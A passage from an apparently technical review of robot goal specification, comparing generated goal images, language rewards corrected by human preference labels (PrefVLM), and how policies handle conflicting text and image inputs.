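| No picture, sentence only | 59.0% | 0.2% | – |
| True image of the finished step | 73.6% | – | 39.0% |
| SGE-Goal | 73.1% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 4.4% | 13.2% |
| SuSIE | 55.8% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, an editor with no robot training | 50.3% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

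With GR-MG, the best generated pictures worked as well as true ones and raised success on single steps by 14 points over the sentence alone. With GHIL-Glue, generated pictures did about 10 points worse than true ones, so the harm from a generator's errors depends on the policy that uses the pictures. On longer tasks, SGE-Goal makes each picture by editing the previous one, so errors accumulate.

The realism of the pictures hardly mattered. Across nine generators, success on single steps had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with photorealism, compared with 0.98 for choosing the right object and 0.92 for showing the right final state. Removing SGE-Goal's prediction of where objects would end up lowered GR-MG's success from 73.1% to 60.1%.

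The researchers also used a simulator designed to predict how policies perform on real robots. In it, the policy succeeded in 12 of 96 attempts with Gemini's pictures and in 8 or 10 with SGE-Goal's, depending on the editor SGE-Goal was built on. These numbers are too close to rank the generators. The researchers didn't report results with true goal images in this test, so it is unclear whether the pictures or the policy caused most of the failures.

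A generated picture also has to show details that the sentence left open, such as which empty slot the book goes in, and a policy or reward that follows the picture closely will treat that slot as the goal. But the person can check the picture before the robot moves, and it is much easier to notice that a picture shows the wrong drawer open than that a reward model gives a higher reward to the wrong drawer.

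### Correcting a language reward by hand

If a reward computed from a sentence is often wrong, a person can correct it by judging some of the robot's attempts. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, did this with comparisons, in which the person says which of two short stretches of behaviour is better. Their system, PrefVLM, works as follows:

1. A vision-language model similar to CLIP scores both stretches by their similarity to the goal sentence, and the higher score becomes a provisional answer.
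2. A separate reward network learns from these answers.
3. If the network's prediction roughly agrees with a provisional answer, the answer stands. If it disagrees strongly, the system reverses the answer. The person judges a random selection of the cases in between.
4. The person's answers train the reward network and a pair of small layers added to the vision-language model.

VICE-RAQ also chose what to ask the person, but it picked the likeliest successes, whereas PrefVLM picks cases that its two models can't settle.

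In five simulated tasks of opening or closing doors, drawers and windows, PrefVLM matched PEBBLE, an existing method that uses no language model, with 1,000 human comparisons instead of 2,000. It needed only 500 when it started with a vision-language model already corrected on a similar task. Neither the language reward alone nor the language model's answers without any from a person ever achieved meaningful success.

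The sentence therefore saved at least half the work, but much remained. At the 44 seconds per comparison that Shankar and colleagues measured with their kitchen robot, 1,000 comparisons would take about 12 hours, though short clips may be quicker to judge. The reward network also received the simulator's true state, so the experiment doesn't show how many comparisons a reward based on camera images would need.

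Labels of success and failure require less from the person. *Robot Fine-Tuning Made Easy* (2023) took them directly from demonstrations. For a question such as "is green cabbage placed in the sink?", it labelled the last three moments of each recording "yes" and all earlier ones "no". Training a vision-language model on these labels made its rewards more accurate. But every "no" came from an attempt that went on to succeed, so the labels include no examples of the wrong vegetable in the sink or of cabbage on the floor.

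Labels can also show how far to trust a reward before anyone trains with it. *VLAW* used its 40 hand-labelled attempts for this. In its plain yes-or-no answers, the model accepted 8 of the 18 failures and rejected 7 of the 22 successes. Forty labels are enough to reveal a problem this large, but not to measure it precisely. The true rate at which the model accepts failures could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

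### Words for what, pictures for how?

In their survey, Yao and colleagues describe a consensus that language should specify what to do, including goals, logical conditions and preferences, while images and video should specify exactly how to do it, including geometry, movement and contact.

Some results fit this division well. Sundaresan and colleagues' policies placed objects slightly more accurately when given pictures, but the policy given the word "upright" was better at standing a can up. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, the sentence indicated that the laptop mattered and the demonstrations showed how the arm should move around it.

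But pictures and demonstrations often also convey what to do. Yu and Mooney's demonstrations showed which of two identical objects to move, and Hwang and colleagues' showed what the person meant by "stay away". In Chatterjee and colleagues' tests, a generated picture helped mainly by showing the right object in the right final state. A sentence is supposed to convey those things too, but the policy apparently got them more reliably from a picture.

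Adding words to a picture doesn't always help either. Chatterjee and colleagues cite results from MUTEX, a policy that accepts several kinds of goal. It succeeded 61.6% of the time with an image, 59.2% with an image and text, and 50.1% with text alone. The difference between the first two is small, but adding text didn't improve the success rate.

These results suggest using a picture for some parts of the goal and a sentence for others, depending on what the system has learned. A picture should identify an object if the system has never learned the word for it. A sentence is better if the system has learned the word and the picture contains many irrelevant details.

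### When the inputs disagree

An inaccurate picture can make a correct sentence less useful. GR-MG succeeded on 59.0% of single steps with only the sentence, but on 55.8% when it also received SuSIE's pictures and 50.3% with those from the untrained FLUX.1 editor. The sentence was the same in all three cases, so the picture must sometimes have overridden it. On five-step tasks, though, adding either set of pictures worked slightly better than the sentence alone, which almost never succeeded.

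Two accurate inputs can also do worse than one if the network combines them badly. When Yu and Mooney simply attached the sentence and demonstration vectors to the policy's image features, success fell to 7.9%, less than half of what either input achieved alone in its standard design. The policy had the same information as before but had not learned to use it.

A policy can also depend so heavily on one input that the other is useless alone. *GIFT*'s policy depended on instructions this way, so its success with both inputs doesn't show how much the image contributed. To find out, a researcher could give the policy a sentence about the left bin and a picture of the right bin, then record which input it follows. Contradictory inputs like these would be a good reason for a robot in use to ask the person before moving.

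Hwang and colleagues tested a version of their system in which the reward model never received the numbers that GPT-4o had marked irrelevant. If GPT-4o wrongly excluded the laptop's position, no number of demonstrations could correct the mistake, and this version did poorly with GPT-4o's labels. The penalty, by contrast, only discourages the reward from depending on those numbers, so demonstrations that consistently avoid the laptop can still outweigh it. The penalty is equally strong whether GPT-4o's interpretation is obvious or a guess, and the researchers suggest making it reflect GPT-4o's uncertainty.
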